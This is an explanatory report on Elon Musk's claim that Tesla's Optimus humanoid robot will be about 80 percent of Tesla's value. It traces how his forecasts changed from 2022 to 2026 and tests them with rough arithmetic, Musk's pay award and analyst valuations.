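# Elon Musk's claim that Optimus robots will be most of Tesla's value

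## What Musk has said about Optimus and Tesla's value

On 1 September 2025 Elon Musk, the chief executive of the American carmaker Tesla, wrote on his social network X that "~80% of Tesla's value will be Optimus". Optimus is Tesla's two-legged, human-shaped robot. The company announced it in August 2021 and began early production at its factory in Fremont, California, in 2026. Shortly before Musk's post, Tesla had published the fourth of its "master plans", strategy documents that it has issued since 2006. Bloomberg pointed out in *Tesla Will Derive 80% of Its Value From Optimus Robot, Musk Says* (2025) that it was the first of these plans to mention robots. Axios reported in *Musk* that the plan was vague and that Musk's followers had many questions about it. Musk's post gave a figure for Optimus's share of Tesla's value, which the plan had left open.

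Musk repeated the 80 percent figure in December 2026 but applied it to a different quantity. He has also claimed that humanoid robots will outnumber people and that their labour will bring abundance for everyone.

### What Tesla sells and how investors price it

Tesla still gets most of its revenue from cars. In September 2025 the share was about three-quarters, according to Axios, and essentially all the cars sold were Model 3s and Model Ys. The rest of the revenue came from energy generation and storage and from services. The *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) lists car plants in California, Shanghai, Berlin and Texas that can together build more than 2.1 million Model 3s and Model Ys a year. The same table lists Optimus as "Construction". The robot line at Fremont has since started up, but Tesla reports no Optimus revenue, as Modern Robotics & A.I. noted in *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting*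 (2026).

Musk's forecasts use several financial measures that are easy to confuse. Revenue is what customers pay a company, usually over a year. Tesla's revenue fell to $94.8 billion in 2025, its first annual decline, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Profit is what remains of revenue after costs. Market capitalisation is the company's total value on the stock market, or the share price times the number of shares. In late January 2026 Tesla had about 3.75 billion shares, according to its *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026), and Fortune (2026) gave the closing price as $431. Tesla's market capitalisation was therefore roughly $1.6 trillion, or 17 times its yearly revenue. The price-earnings ratio is market capitalisation divided by yearly profit, so a company worth $20 billion that earns $1 billion a year has a ratio of 20. Investors usually accept a high ratio because they expect profit to grow.

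Musk did not define "value" in his post. The natural reading is market capitalisation, since he had used that measure for Optimus the year before. By that measure, a business can account for much of a company's value while bringing in no revenue, because shareholders pay today for profits they expect years from now. They discount those profits for the wait and the risk.

### Forecasts from 2022 to early 2025

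Musk made an early version of the claim on an earnings call on 26 January 2022, when he said Optimus had "the potential to be more significant than the vehicle business over time". Tesla had shown little of the robot by then. Musk had introduced it five months earlier with a human dancing on stage (BNN Bloomberg, 2022). He expected the first robots to work in Tesla's own factories.

Barrett (2022), who covered the call for Fortune, also reported Musk's reasoning. "The foundation of the economy is labor," Musk said, and he described capital equipment as "distilled labor", which seems to mean that a machine stores the work of the people who built it. If a company can manufacture a machine that does general work, it is in effect manufacturing workers, and an economy with enough of these machines has no labour shortage. Musk made this argument when American employers were struggling to hire,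 and most of what he has said since about abundance follows from it.

At Tesla's annual shareholder meeting in Texas on 13 June 2024, Musk called Optimus "a $25 trillion dollar market cap situation" and added that getting there would take an immense amount of work (EVwire, 2024). The figure is based on a hoped-for yearly profit of about $1 trillion and a price-earnings ratio of 20 to 25. Musk gave no time frame for the profit, according to The Standard's *Musk primes Tesla faithfuls for Optimus*. Tesla then had two prototypes on a production line in California, moving battery cells into shipping containers. Musk said "quite a few" others were moving around the company's offices in Palo Alto.

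Near the start of Teslarati's *Tesla 2024 Annual Shareholder Meeting transcript* (2024), Tesla's general counsel says that statements about the business outlook are predictions, that actual events could differ materially, and that the company accepts no obligation to update them. He gave much the same warning in December 2026. The warning is boilerplate, but it bears on whether the $25 trillion figure should be treated as company guidance.

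On the earnings call of 29 January 2025, seven months after the Texas meeting, Musk talked about revenue rather than market capitalisation, saying that Optimus could by itself generate "north of $10 trillion in revenue" (Fortune 2025). A separate summary of the call, also from Fortune (2025), places this in the long term and adds that the robot could become the most valuable part of the business. It is unclear from the quote whether he meant $10 trillion a year or over the life of the product. Either way, the sum is more than a hundred times Tesla's total revenue in 2025.

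Tesla had just reported its first drop in yearly vehicle sales in a decade. The September post also followed a decline. Tesla's worldwide sales had fallen 13 percent in the first half of 2025, Rogelberg (2025) wrote in *As EV sales continue to plummet, Elon Musk says Optimus robots will*. Falling sales explain Musk's emphasis on robots better than they explain the idea itself, because his 2022 remark came well before the slump.

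### Master Plan Part IV and the 80 percent post

Tesla's *Master Plan Part IV* (2025) is a short document, and much of it is general sentiment. Tesla names its goal as "sustainable abundance", by which it means plentiful goods and services through AI, robots and clean energy. Five guiding principles follow:

- "Growth is infinite." Growth in one area need not come at the expense of another, and better technology can remedy shortages of resources.
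- "Innovation removes constraints." Tesla's example is the battery, which few people once thought cheap enough to move transport away from fossil fuels.
- "Technology solves tangible problems." This is the heading under which Optimus appears, after solar power, battery storage and self-driving vehicles.
- "Autonomy must benefit all of humanity." Tesla says that its test for autonomous technology is whether it improves human life.
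- "Greater access drives greater growth." Affordable products, available at scale, are supposed to widen opportunity and save people time.

In its three-sentence passage on Optimus, Tesla writes that the robot is changing how people see labour, how much labour there is and what it can do. It adds that machines can take over monotonous or dangerous jobs, and that the robot's mission is to "give people back more time to do what they love". The claim about labour supply is Musk's 2022 argument in softer language.

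The plan has no production target, price, date or sum of money for Optimus. The 80 percent figure comes from Musk's post and appears neither in the plan nor on the *Master Plan Part IV* page that Tesla put up for shareholders before their 2025 meeting. On that page, Tesla explains sustainable abundance through "Bots, Robotaxi and Full Self-Driving", the last two being its driverless taxi service and its driver-assistance software. In the plan's closing pages, Tesla recalls how it used profits from a sports car to pay for the Model S and Model X, and then repeated the process for the Model 3 and Model Y, a sequence that an outsider could have checked step by step. Tesla gives no such sequence for the robot, only a warning that the challenge will be "extremely difficult" and that critics will seize on every setback. Musk acknowledged that the plan lacked specifics and said more would follow,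 according to Axios.

The post is more definite than the plan, but in it Musk gave Optimus's share of Tesla's value without a total or a year. Eighty percent of a company worth $1 trillion is a very different prediction from 80 percent of one worth $25 trillion. If Tesla's car business collapsed, even a fairly small robot business could reach 80 percent of what was left. Musk plainly does not mean this, and the earlier forecasts show the scale he has in mind, but the percentage alone does not commit him to that scale.

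### The shareholder meetings of 2025 and 2026

Two months after the post, on 6 November 2025, shareholders met at Tesla's Texas factory and approved a pay award for Musk that depends partly on Optimus. Its conditions include deploying a million robots and raising Tesla's market capitalisation from about $1.1 trillion to $8.5 trillion over ten years, EVwire reported. The award gave Musk a direct financial interest in both the robot and the share price, though that is no reason to dismiss what he says about them. Robots danced on stage at the meeting, and what Musk said Optimus would do had grown well beyond factory work. Molla, in *The wildest stuff Elon Musk said at Tesla's shareholder meeting*, summed up one of the promises as a robot that "cures poverty".

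Musk used the 80 percent figure again at the next annual meeting, on 3 December 2026. He said Optimus might eventually bring in around that share of Tesla's revenue, and Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat driverless car with no steering wheel or pedals, about 15 percent. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported those two numbers in English. *特斯拉股东会实录* (史, 2026), written for the Chinese financial news service Cailianshe, also gives the remaining 5 percent, for all of Tesla's other businesses, and reports that Musk stressed the split was only a rough estimate. That 5 percent would have to include the Model Y, the batteries and nearly everything else that brings in Tesla's revenue today.

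Optimus could bring in 80 percent of Tesla's revenue without making up 80 percent of its value, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose Tesla takes in $100, with $80 from robots at a 5 percent profit margin, $15 from Cybercabs at a 40 percent margin, and $5 from businesses that break even. The robots then earn $4 and the Cybercabs $6. Optimus would bring in 80 percent of the revenue but only 40 percent of the profit, so investors would probably not assign it 80 percent of the value. These margins are invented, but any two businesses with different margins will have different shares of revenue and profit. Musk seems to hold both views. In *马斯克重磅表态：特斯拉80%收入将来自机器人*, another Chinese report of the meeting, 肖 (2026) writes that Tesla's value will come mainly from humanoid robots, but gives no percentage.

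He also told shareholders that companies good at AI and at scaling up robots could be worth more than the entire American economy, according to 中财网's *马斯克股东会上：Optimus或贡献特斯拉80%收入* (2026). The United States produces a little over $30 trillion a year, so the remark again suggests a valuation on the scale of his $25 trillion figure from 2024. The comparison is loose, since an economy's size is a yearly flow of output and a company's worth is a single sum.

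### More robots than people, and abundance

In October 2024, Musk predicted by video to an investment conference in Riyadh that humanoid robots would outnumber people by 2040 and number at least 10 billion. At the December 2026 meeting, he made a narrower prediction, that every American home would have at least one robot and perhaps several.

*Musk Said Robots Will Outproduce All Humans, Then Promised Austin 30,000 Jobs* (Phillips, 2026) reported a similar-sounding claim from September 2026, when Musk promised that a billion humanoid robots would outproduce all of humanity within a decade. This would take a tenth as many robots as the 2040 forecast, but they would have to be extraordinarily productive. Because the world has 8 billion people, each robot would have to do the work of several human workers, by moving faster or by working through the night.

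Musk gave his fullest recent description of abundance at the December meeting, where he told shareholders that the most likely future was "universal high income, not basic income", one "where anyone can really have almost anything they want", according to KSL's *Elon Musk's robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet*. Basic income usually means a modest flat payment from the state to everyone. Musk instead imagines goods and services so plentiful that everybody lives well, with better medical care than people get today. He opened his talk with the slogan "Accelerate Amazing Abundance" and said he hoped for a future closer to *Star Trek* than to *The Terminator*, 史 reported. He went further in 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), where he calls superintelligence combined with humanoid robots the only path he can foresee to a good future.

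Since 2022, Musk has added the idea that the robots would make more robots. Teams of them would also build houses and repair cars, and 中财网 reports that he called this process a "robot explosion". If robots can make robots, the supply of labour no longer depends on the number of people, and output can keep growing until something else runs short, such as energy, materials or chips.

That argument is about how much an economy can produce, and Musk gives less detail about who would receive the output. The examples he gave in December, an Uber driver who manages a fleet of driverless cars and a builder who leads a crew of Optimus robots, were about work. He also expects Tesla's own workforce to grow substantially. 史 contrasts this with an essay published a week earlier by Feng Ji, the producer of the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*. Feng fears that ordinary people will lose their share of growth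 once companies can buy mental work directly from AI models, and he proposes paying out part of the extra wealth equally to everyone as a public dividend. Musk's "universal high income" describes an outcome but, unlike Feng's proposal, doesn't include a mechanism for reaching it.

Musk's prediction of abundance is also in some tension with his claim that Optimus will make up 80 percent of Tesla's value. Robot labour will make everyone rich only if it becomes very cheap, but Optimus will make Tesla worth tens of trillions of dollars only if Tesla keeps a good profit on it. An argument for abundance therefore doesn't necessarily support the valuation, though both could happen if Tesla sells enough robots and its rivals stay behind.

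### What stayed fixed and what moved

| Date | What Musk measured | Long-run forecast | Deadline for it | Promise for the near term | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 January 2022 | Importance relative to cars | Could exceed the car business | "Over time" | In production by the end of 2023 | Barrett |
| 13 June 2024 | Market capitalisation | $25 trillion | None | Over 1,000 robots, maybe a few thousand, in Tesla's factories in 2025 | EVwire |
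| 29 January 2025 | Revenue | Over $10 trillion | None | Several thousand robots built in 2025 | Fortune |
| 1 September 2025 | Share of value | About 80 percent | None | None in the post | Rogelberg |
| 6 November 2025 | Social effect | An end to poverty | None | Production to start in 2026 | Molla |
| 3 December 2026 | Share of revenue | About 80 percent | None | A "very useful" robot, made at scale, around the fourth quarter of 2027 | KSL |

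For almost five years, Musk has consistently said that Optimus will matter more than Tesla's cars because it supplies labour. He has changed the measure nearly every time, which makes his statements hard to combine into a single forecast. He applied the number 80 first to value and later to revenue, so a reader who sees only the headlines could easily mistake the December 2026 statement for a repetition of the first.

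Musk's near-term dates have slipped. In January 2022 he expected production in just under two years, and in December 2026 he still put production at scale about a year away. The later target is also harder, since it means making useful robots in volume and not just starting production. Musk has become more cautious about the early stages, warning in January 2026 that the first output would be "agonizingly slow", but he has never shown the same caution about the size of the eventual business. None of his forecasts of Tesla's long-run value or revenue from Optimus gives a year, so no single year's results can prove them wrong, whereas the promises in the fifth column can be checked against what Tesla built.

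## What the numbers would require

Musk's long-run forecasts imply numbers, such as robots sold per year and profit per robot, that readers can compare with what factories make today. Musk did one of these calculations himself in 2024. The others in this section are rough arithmetic from published figures, not forecasts by Musk or Tesla.

### Four times everything else

If Optimus is 80 percent of Tesla's value, it is worth four times as much as the rest of the company, including the cars, driverless taxis and batteries. The dollar value this requires depends on what the rest is worth. If the rest of Tesla is worth $500 billion, Optimus has to be worth $2 trillion. If the rest shrinks to $100 billion, Optimus only has to be worth $400 billion, and Musk's forecast would come true with Tesla worth $500 billion, about a third of its current value. Tesla's current market capitalisation is about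 $1.5 trillion, based on the 3.95 billion shares given for mid-October 2026 in Tesla's *Form 10-Q* (2026) and the closing price of $386.47 on 21 October reported by 苏 (2026) in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*.

Musk's percentage is easy to apply to the wrong total. Shortly after his post, Fortune (2025) wrote that 80 percent would value the robot programme at roughly $20 trillion "based on Tesla's current market capitalization". Tesla was then worth a little over $1 trillion, and 80 percent of that is less than $0.9 trillion. The $20 trillion is 80 percent of $25 trillion, a figure Musk had given the year before. Applying the percentage to that figure is also doubtful, because he gave it as the value of Optimus alone, not of all Tesla.

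In the same 2024 talk, Musk valued driverless vehicles at $5 trillion to $7 trillion. With Optimus at $25 trillion, the robot would make up 78 to 83 percent of the combined total. His later figure of 80 percent may have come from this calculation, though that is a guess.

### The $25 trillion sum

Musk began with how many humanoid robots the world would want, which he put at 10 billion, "maybe 20 or 30 billion", as The Driven (2024) quoted him. Teslarati's transcript has "10 million" at this point, evidently a slip, since Musk uses 10 billion later in the same talk. He then went through these steps:

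1. Manufacturers worldwide sell about 1 billion humanoid robots a year.
2. Tesla has 10 percent of the market, so it sells 100 million.
3. Each robot costs $10,000 to make and sells for $20,000, which leaves $10,000.
4. Tesla therefore makes about $1 trillion of profit a year.
5. Investors pay 20 to 25 times that profit for the business.

With the higher price-to-earnings ratio, Tesla's value would be 1 billion × 10% × ($20,000 − $10,000) × 25 = $25 trillion. The lower ratio gives $20 trillion, the figure Musk mentioned first.

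The multiplication is correct, but Musk counted the entire gap between price and manufacturing cost as profit, leaving nothing for research, selling, warranty repairs or tax. Tax alone, at the US federal rate of 21 percent, would reduce the $25 trillion to just under $20 trillion.

The table shows how the $25 trillion figure changes when one assumption is worse than Musk's and the others stay the same. "Worse" means higher for the cost and lower for everything else.

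| Assumption | Musk's figure | Value if 25 percent worse | Value if 50 percent worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots sold worldwide each year | 1 billion | $18.75 trillion | $12.5 trillion |
| Tesla's share of sales | 10 percent | $18.75 trillion | $12.5 trillion |
| Cost of making a robot | $10,000 | $18.75 trillion | $12.5 trillion |
| Price-earnings ratio | 25 | $18.75 trillion | $12.5 trillion |
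| Selling price | $20,000 | $12.5 trillion | Zero |

A given percentage change in price affects profit more than the same change in any other input, because only half the price is profit. If Tesla had to sell at $10,000, it would earn nothing even if it shipped 100 million robots a year.

The $10,000 cost figure already looks too low. Juurikas (2025), in *Roundup*, reported that by November 2025 Tesla's goal was a production cost of $20,000 per robot at scale, which was Musk's selling price the year before. In December 2026, 凤凰网科技 reported that the robot's manufacturing cost was approaching the expected cost of a Cybercab. It gave no amount, but Tesla has opened Cybercab orders at $29,990, so the robot's cost is unlikely to be close to $10,000. To make $10,000 of profit on a robot that costs $20,000, Tesla would have to charge $30,000 and still find 100 million buyers a year.

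Of Musk's assumptions, production volume is the furthest from being met. He assumes 100 million robots a year, which he noted is roughly the number of vehicles the whole car industry makes annually. Tesla reportedly built 464,391 vehicles in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would need to make more than 50 times as many robots as vehicles each year. At 1 million robots a year, the planned capacity of the Fremont line, Musk's other assumptions give a profit of $10 billion and a value of $250 billion, or 1 percent of his total.

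The optimistic part of Musk's calculation is the trillion dollars of profit. The price-earnings ratio of 20 or 25 is the most conservative part. Tesla earned $787 million in that same quarter, and four such quarters would put its current ratio near 500.

### The December 2026 split

Musk's rough split of long-run revenue (80 percent Optimus, 15 percent Cybercab, 5 percent everything else) also lacks a total. If "everything else" brought in as much as the whole company did in 2025, $94.83 billion, total revenue would be about $1.9 trillion and Optimus revenue about $1.5 trillion. At $20,000 to $30,000 a robot, Tesla would have to sell between 50 million and 76 million robots a year.

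Fremont's planned capacity is 1 million robots a year. Musk has also spoken of a line for 10 million in Texas, where Tesla has begun building a second robot factory. At full capacity, the two factories would make 11 million a year, between a seventh and just over a fifth of what the split would require.

Cybercab's 15 percent would be about $285 billion, equal to sales of 9.5 million cars a year at $29,990 each. Musk's long-term target of one car every ten seconds would yield 3.2 million a year if production never stopped. Fares could make up some of the difference, since Tesla also runs Cybercabs as taxis.

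A smaller robot business could produce the same split if the rest of Tesla shrank. Selling one million robots a year at $30,000 each would bring in $30 billion. For that to be 80 percent of revenue, Tesla's total would have to fall to $37.5 billion, with less than $2 billion from "everything else". Musk claimed in January 2025 that Optimus could bring in more than $10 trillion. If he meant yearly revenue, Tesla would need to sell 500 million robots a year at $20,000 each to reach $10 trillion, and the 5 percent from "everything else" would be $625 billion, more than six times Tesla's total revenue in 2025.

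Leasing robots or charging for their software would reduce the number Tesla has to build. Once the fleet stops growing, yearly revenue equals the number of robots built each year times what each one earns over its life. A robot that sells for $20,000 and has a $300 monthly software fee for five years earns $38,000, so Tesla would need to build about 40 million a year to reach $1.5 trillion. If it instead rented out each robot for $1,000 a month for five years, it would need 25 million a year. Those fees are invented, but at these rates the requirement falls by a half or two-thirds and Tesla would still need dozens of factories like Fremont. Tesla would also have to pay for the rented robots before collecting the rent, and building 25 million a year at $20,000 each would cost $500 billion a year.

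### The 2025 pay award

Musk's pay award sets contractual targets for Tesla's market capitalisation and operations. Shareholders approved it by 1.89 billion votes to 565 million, or 77 percent of the votes for and against, according to Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025). It covers about 424 million shares in twelve equal instalments. For the first, Tesla must reach a market capitalisation of $2 trillion and meet one of twelve operational goals. Each further instalment requires a higher market capitalisation and one more goal, up to $8.5 trillion and all twelve. Musk has ten years from September 2025 to meet the targets.

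Four of the goals are for products: 20 million vehicles delivered, 10 million subscriptions to Tesla's driving software, 1 million robotaxis in service and 1 million "Bots" delivered. The other eight are for adjusted EBITDA, which is profit before interest, tax, depreciation, share-based pay and a few other items. They rise from $50 billion to $400 billion, and Tesla must earn the $400 billion in three separate twelve-month periods. Tesla's proxy material includes a press estimate that reaching $400 billion would require more than 24 times the profit Tesla made in 2024.

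The goal of delivering a million robots is small next to the others. At $30,000 each, they would bring in $30 billion over as much as a decade, and Tesla took in more than three times that in 2025. "Bot" is defined loosely as any mobile AI product other than a vehicle, so it need not look human. But delivery normally means handing control to a third party, so robots that Tesla keeps in its own factories would probably not count. Musk could in principle collect eleven of the twelve instalments without meeting the robot goal, because the eleventh requires any eleven goals. After the third year, the board can excuse a missed robot goal if outside events, such as government restrictions on the supply chain, interfered and the market capitalisation is high enough.

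If Tesla were worth $8.5 trillion and Optimus made up 80 percent of that, Optimus would be worth $6.8 trillion. At a price-earnings ratio of 25, it would have to earn $272 billion a year. At Musk's figure of $10,000 in profit per robot, Tesla would have to sell about 27 million robots every year, while the award's goal is 1 million over ten years. Meeting that goal would therefore be little evidence for the 80 percent claim.

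### More robots than people

In a steady state, the number of robots in use equals yearly output times average lifetime. To keep 8 billion robots working, manufacturers must build 800 million a year if each lasts ten years, or 1.6 billion a year if each lasts five. Even 800 million is eight times the car industry's yearly output. At $20,000 each, that many robots would cost buyers $16 trillion a year, about half of what the American economy produces.

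Musk's 2024 figures of a billion robots a year and 10 billion in use are consistent if each robot lasts ten years. His upper figure of 30 billion would require the robots to last thirty years or output to triple. Thirty years is a long time for a robot's hands to keep working. Musk told shareholders in December 2026 that a human hand repairs itself, while a robot's has to be both dexterous and durable, 史 reported.

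His deadline of 2040 is the harder part. Suppose that all manufacturers together build 1 million humanoids in 2028 and then double output every year. By the end of 2040 they would have built 8.2 billion, including 4.1 billion in that year alone. That would be about one for each person alive today, if none had worn out. Industries have doubled output several years in a row from a small base, but twelve consecutive doublings would be extraordinary for a physical product of this size.

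In November 2025 Musk went further, suggesting that there could be tens of billions of Optimus robots, with three to five in business use for every personal one, as Juurikas reported. One personal robot for each of 8 billion people would mean a total of 32 billion to 48 billion. In 2024 Musk had put Tesla's share of the market at only a tenth.

### Who keeps the gains from robot labour

Suppose a robot lasts five years and replaces a worker who costs an employer $40,000 a year. Leaving out electricity and repairs, it saves the employer $200,000. On Musk's 2024 figures, Tesla spends $10,000 to make the robot and charges $20,000. The total gain is $190,000, of which Tesla keeps $10,000, or about 5 percent. The employer gets the rest at first. If its competitors buy robots too, they will undercut one another until most of the saving reaches customers as lower prices, which is how cheap robot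 labour would produce abundance.

It would be normal for Tesla to keep only a small share of the value Optimus creates. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators in the United States kept about 2 percent of the total gain from their innovations, with nearly all the rest going to consumers. This is an average, and a few firms have done far better, so the estimate doesn't rule out a very profitable Optimus. But it suggests that a technology can be worth many trillions of dollars to the world while its maker is worth far less.

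This sum leaves out the workers whom the robots replace. *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, describes automation as taking tasks away from workers while also raising productivity, which increases demand for the tasks that remain. Whether workers gain overall depends partly on how fast new tasks appear for them. The builder in Musk's example, who leads a crew of robots, has a new task in this sense. But a robot that can do almost any physical job can also do many of the new tasks. People who own neither robots nor shares would then depend on low prices and whatever income the state provides.

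Tesla's profit depends on whether rivals can sell a similar robot. In Teslarati's transcript, Musk argues that they will struggle because Tesla found no supply chain for the motors, gearboxes and sensors that a humanoid needs and had to design them all itself, which he thinks a startup would find very hard or impossible. A competitor would also need an efficient onboard computer, AI that copes with the physical world, and the ability to manufacture at scale, which he considers much harder than building a prototype. A large fleet also collects data, which improves the software and so attracts more buyers. Apple has long taken most of the smartphone industry's profit with a minority of its sales, so a 10 percent share is compatible with a high margin.

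This is a serious argument, but Tesla's experience with cars is discouraging. Tesla had an early lead in electric vehicles, a large fleet and its own software, but its gross margin on cars, excluding regulatory credits, was only 18.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to 苏. Musk assumes a gross margin of 50 percent for the robots. The car margin was up from 15.4 percent a year earlier, even though the average price of Tesla's cars fell. Tesla attributed the increase partly to growing software subscriptions, which gives some support to the view that software protects profit.

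Scarce parts could also keep margins high. A million robots need about 14 million harmonic reducers, the compact precision gears used in their joints, and Xiao puts that at six times current world output. If Tesla alone learns to make them cheaply, it can charge a premium. But until someone does, the shortage limits how many robots Tesla can sell, and reaching $25 trillion requires high volume as well as a high margin.

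Musk's "robot explosion" makes lasting scarcity less likely. If Optimus robots can build more robots, a rival could buy some and use them in its own factory, unless Tesla refuses to sell to competitors or restricts what its software will do. Anyone could then buy manufacturing skill, which Musk claims as one of Tesla's advantages. If competition cut the profit on each robot from $10,000 to $1,000, Tesla would need to sell a billion robots a year, the entire world market in Musk's 2024 calculation, to make its trillion dollars.

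## How analysts value Optimus and what sceptics object

Tesla's share price already includes some value for robots that the company has not yet sold. Some financial analysts estimate that part at far below Musk's 80 percent, mostly because of how they account for time and risk. Other investors argue that even Tesla's current price is too high, though much of their case concerns driverless taxis.

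### Tesla's valuation in December 2026

Tesla's shares closed at $424.76 on 3 December 2026, the day of the shareholder meeting, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Moves Tesla and Lucid Targets in Opposite Directions* (2026). At that price, the 3.95 billion shares in Tesla's October filing give the company a market capitalisation of about $1.68 trillion.

Tesla's price-earnings ratio depends heavily on which measure of profit one uses. 易 (2026) reported in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* that third-quarter net profit was $787 million, 43 percent less than a year earlier. Four such quarters would now give a ratio of about 530. Analysts usually prefer adjusted earnings, which leave out share-based pay and a few other items. In the third quarter these were $0.48 a share, compared with net profit of about $0.20. In mid-October analysts on average expected $1.73 a share for 2026, apparently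 on the adjusted basis, which gives a ratio of about 245. Their 2028 forecast still gives a ratio of 166.

Tesla's early-December share price may also reflect a factor unrelated to robots, the prospect of a merger with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. *Tesla, SpaceX end talks to combine companies over core disagreement* (Betz, 2026) reported that the two companies disclosed on 7 December that their merger talks had ended because they could not agree on valuation and other terms. Tesla's shares fell 8.7 percent, according to Inquisitr's *Tesla shares fall 8.7% as Elon Musk's SpaceX merger talks end* (2026). That is roughly $145 billion of Tesla's market value.

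### From a distant profit to a value today

In a sum-of-the-parts valuation, an analyst values each of Tesla's businesses separately. The analyst forecasts each business's profit or cash flow, works out what that is worth today, and adds up the results. The analyst then adds Tesla's cash, subtracts its debt, and divides by the number of shares. The result is the basis for a price target, the price the analyst expects the shares to reach, usually within a year.

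Discounting is the most important step in valuing Optimus. An investor who wants a return of 10 percent a year will pay $100 today for $110 a year from now. For a longer wait, the investor divides the future amount by 1.1 once for each year. If Optimus were to be worth $20 trillion in 20 years, for example, the investor would divide by 1.1 twenty times, or by about 6.73 in total, and get a value today of about $3 trillion. If that outcome had a 10 percent chance of happening and Optimus were otherwise worthless, the value today would fall to about $0.3 trillion, or $75 per Tesla share.

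That is 18 percent of the December share price, so an investor can take Musk's vision seriously and still think that Optimus makes up less than a fifth of Tesla's current value.

Small changes in the inputs matter a great deal over such long periods. At a discount rate of 15 percent a year instead of 10, the $3 trillion becomes $1.2 trillion. If the rate stays at 10 percent but success comes in ten years instead of twenty, it becomes $7.7 trillion. Both the discount rate and the probability of success are partly matters of judgement. An analyst who raises the rate to allow for failure and also multiplies by a probability of success may be counting the same risk twice.

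### What Morgan Stanley and ARK assign to the robot

The investment bank Morgan Stanley values Optimus separately within its price target for Tesla. Andrew Percoco took over the bank's Tesla coverage in December 2025 from Adam Jonas, a well-known Tesla bull. Percoco raised the target from $410 to $425 but lowered the rating to "equal-weight", which roughly means hold. The new target included $60 a share for humanoid robots, according to Yahoo Finance's *Tesla Stock Drops As New Morgan Stanley Analyst Downgrades Shares, Citing Valuation*. *Tesla Faces a Tougher Risk-Reward Setup* (2025) explains that he had already halved this figure to allow for a 50 percent chance of failure. He valued the car business lower, at $55 a share.

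Morgan Stanley has revised its target several times since, including a cut from $417 to $400 that 中金在线's *大摩：将特斯拉目标价下调至400美元* (2026) reported in July. The fullest breakdown, from 16 October, is in 金融界's *大摩：Robotaxi贡献特斯拉(TSLA.US)目标价120美元/股 Roadster凸显与SpaceX技术协同潜力* (2026). Percoco assigned $44 of the $400 to cars, $35 to energy, $120 to robotaxis and $145 to network services, mostly subscriptions to Tesla's driving software. He assigned the remaining $56 to humanoids, again after a 50 percent discount. He assumed that by 2040 Tesla would have about 5 million robotaxis earning $1.33 a mile, and that 80 percent of potential users would take the network services at $240 a month.

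Six days later, after Tesla's third-quarter results, he raised his overall price target to $410 and lowered the humanoid part to $55, according to 金融界's *大摩看好特斯拉(TSLA.US)自动驾驶业务加速扩张 上调目标价至410美元* (2026). He still thought the robot's long-term prospects were promising, but expected large-scale deployment to take longer. On 4 December the bank raised its overall target again, to $440.

Morgan Stanley's valuation of Optimus fell from $60 to $55 per Tesla share during the year in which Tesla began making the robot. Tesla's share count rose by about 5 percent between January and October, which spreads the same value over more shares, so the estimate for the whole robot business has probably hardly changed. At $55 a share, that estimate is about $217 billion.

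| Who and when | Tesla's value per share | Part for Optimus | Optimus's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, December 2025 | $425 | $60 | 14 percent |
| Morgan Stanley, 16 October 2026 | $400 | $56 | 14 percent |
| Morgan Stanley, 22 October 2026 | $410 | $55 | 13 percent |
| ARK Invest, forecast for 2029 | None given here | None given here | At most 10 percent |
| Musk, long run | None | None | About 80 percent |

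The 50 percent discount explains only part of the gap between Optimus's share of the valuation and Musk's 80 percent. Without the discount, Optimus would account for $112 of a total of $456 a share in the 16 October valuation, or 25 percent. To reach 80 percent with the rest of Tesla at Percoco's latest values, Optimus would have to be worth $1,420 a share, 26 times his figure, and Tesla as a whole would be worth about $7 trillion.

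ARK Invest, a fund manager and one of Tesla's most enthusiastic backers, expects most of Tesla's value to come from robotaxis rather than Optimus. Axios reported that ARK said, a few days before Musk's post in September 2025, that robotaxis alone could make up 90 percent of Tesla's enterprise value (market capitalisation plus debt minus cash) by 2029. That would leave at most 10 percent for Optimus, the cars and the batteries together. Musk was talking about a later, unspecified time, so he and ARK could both be right.

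EconoTimes noted that other analysts' targets in early December ranged from $128.11 to $600, with an average of $421.98. Even the $600 target would leave only $245 for Optimus, or 41 percent, after subtracting the $355 that Percoco assigned to the other businesses in October. An analyst with a target that high very likely also values robotaxis more highly than Percoco did, so Optimus's share would be lower.

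Many of those who publish these opinions have something to gain from them. Morgan Stanley sells research and banking services, ARK's funds have long held Tesla shares, and Musk is Tesla's largest individual shareholder. Among the sceptics, the investor Michael Burry sells a newsletter, while Steve Eisman says he has no money invested for or against Tesla.

### The whole market and Tesla's part of it

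CNN reported in December 2026 that Barclays forecasts a humanoid robot market of $200 billion by 2035 and Morgan Stanley forecasts one of $5 trillion by 2050. Both forecasts cover all manufacturers. If the figures are yearly sales, as is normal for such forecasts, the market would have to grow by about 24 percent a year between 2035 and 2050 to match both. Musk's 2024 calculation implied yearly sales of $20 trillion, four times Morgan Stanley's figure for 2050.

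The same bank that expects a $5 trillion market values Tesla's robots at only $55 a share, and rough arithmetic shows how the two figures can be consistent. If Tesla took 10 percent of that market, the share Musk assumed in 2024, and kept 20 percent of its sales as profit, it would earn $100 billion a year. At a price-earnings ratio of 25, the business would be worth $2.5 trillion in 2050, or about $254 billion today when discounted at 10 percent a year for 24 years. A 50 percent chance of failure would reduce that to $127 billion, or $32 a share. These are not Percoco's inputs, but doubling Tesla's market share would give $64 a share, close to his result.

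The calculation can also start from Tesla's market capitalisation, 80 percent of which was $1.34 trillion in early December. An investor who paid that much for Optimus today would need it to be worth about $3.2 trillion by 2035 to earn 10 percent a year. At 25 times earnings, Tesla would have to earn $127 billion from robots that year, which is 63 percent of the total market in the Barclays forecast. Even if Tesla made every humanoid sold in the world, it would need to keep 63 cents of each dollar of sales as profit.

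By 2050 the business would have to be worth $13.2 trillion and earn about $530 billion a year. Earning that much in a $5 trillion market would require a 53 percent share at a 20 percent profit margin, or a 21 percent share at the 50 percent margin Musk assumed. Profits earned before 2050 would lower these requirements somewhat.

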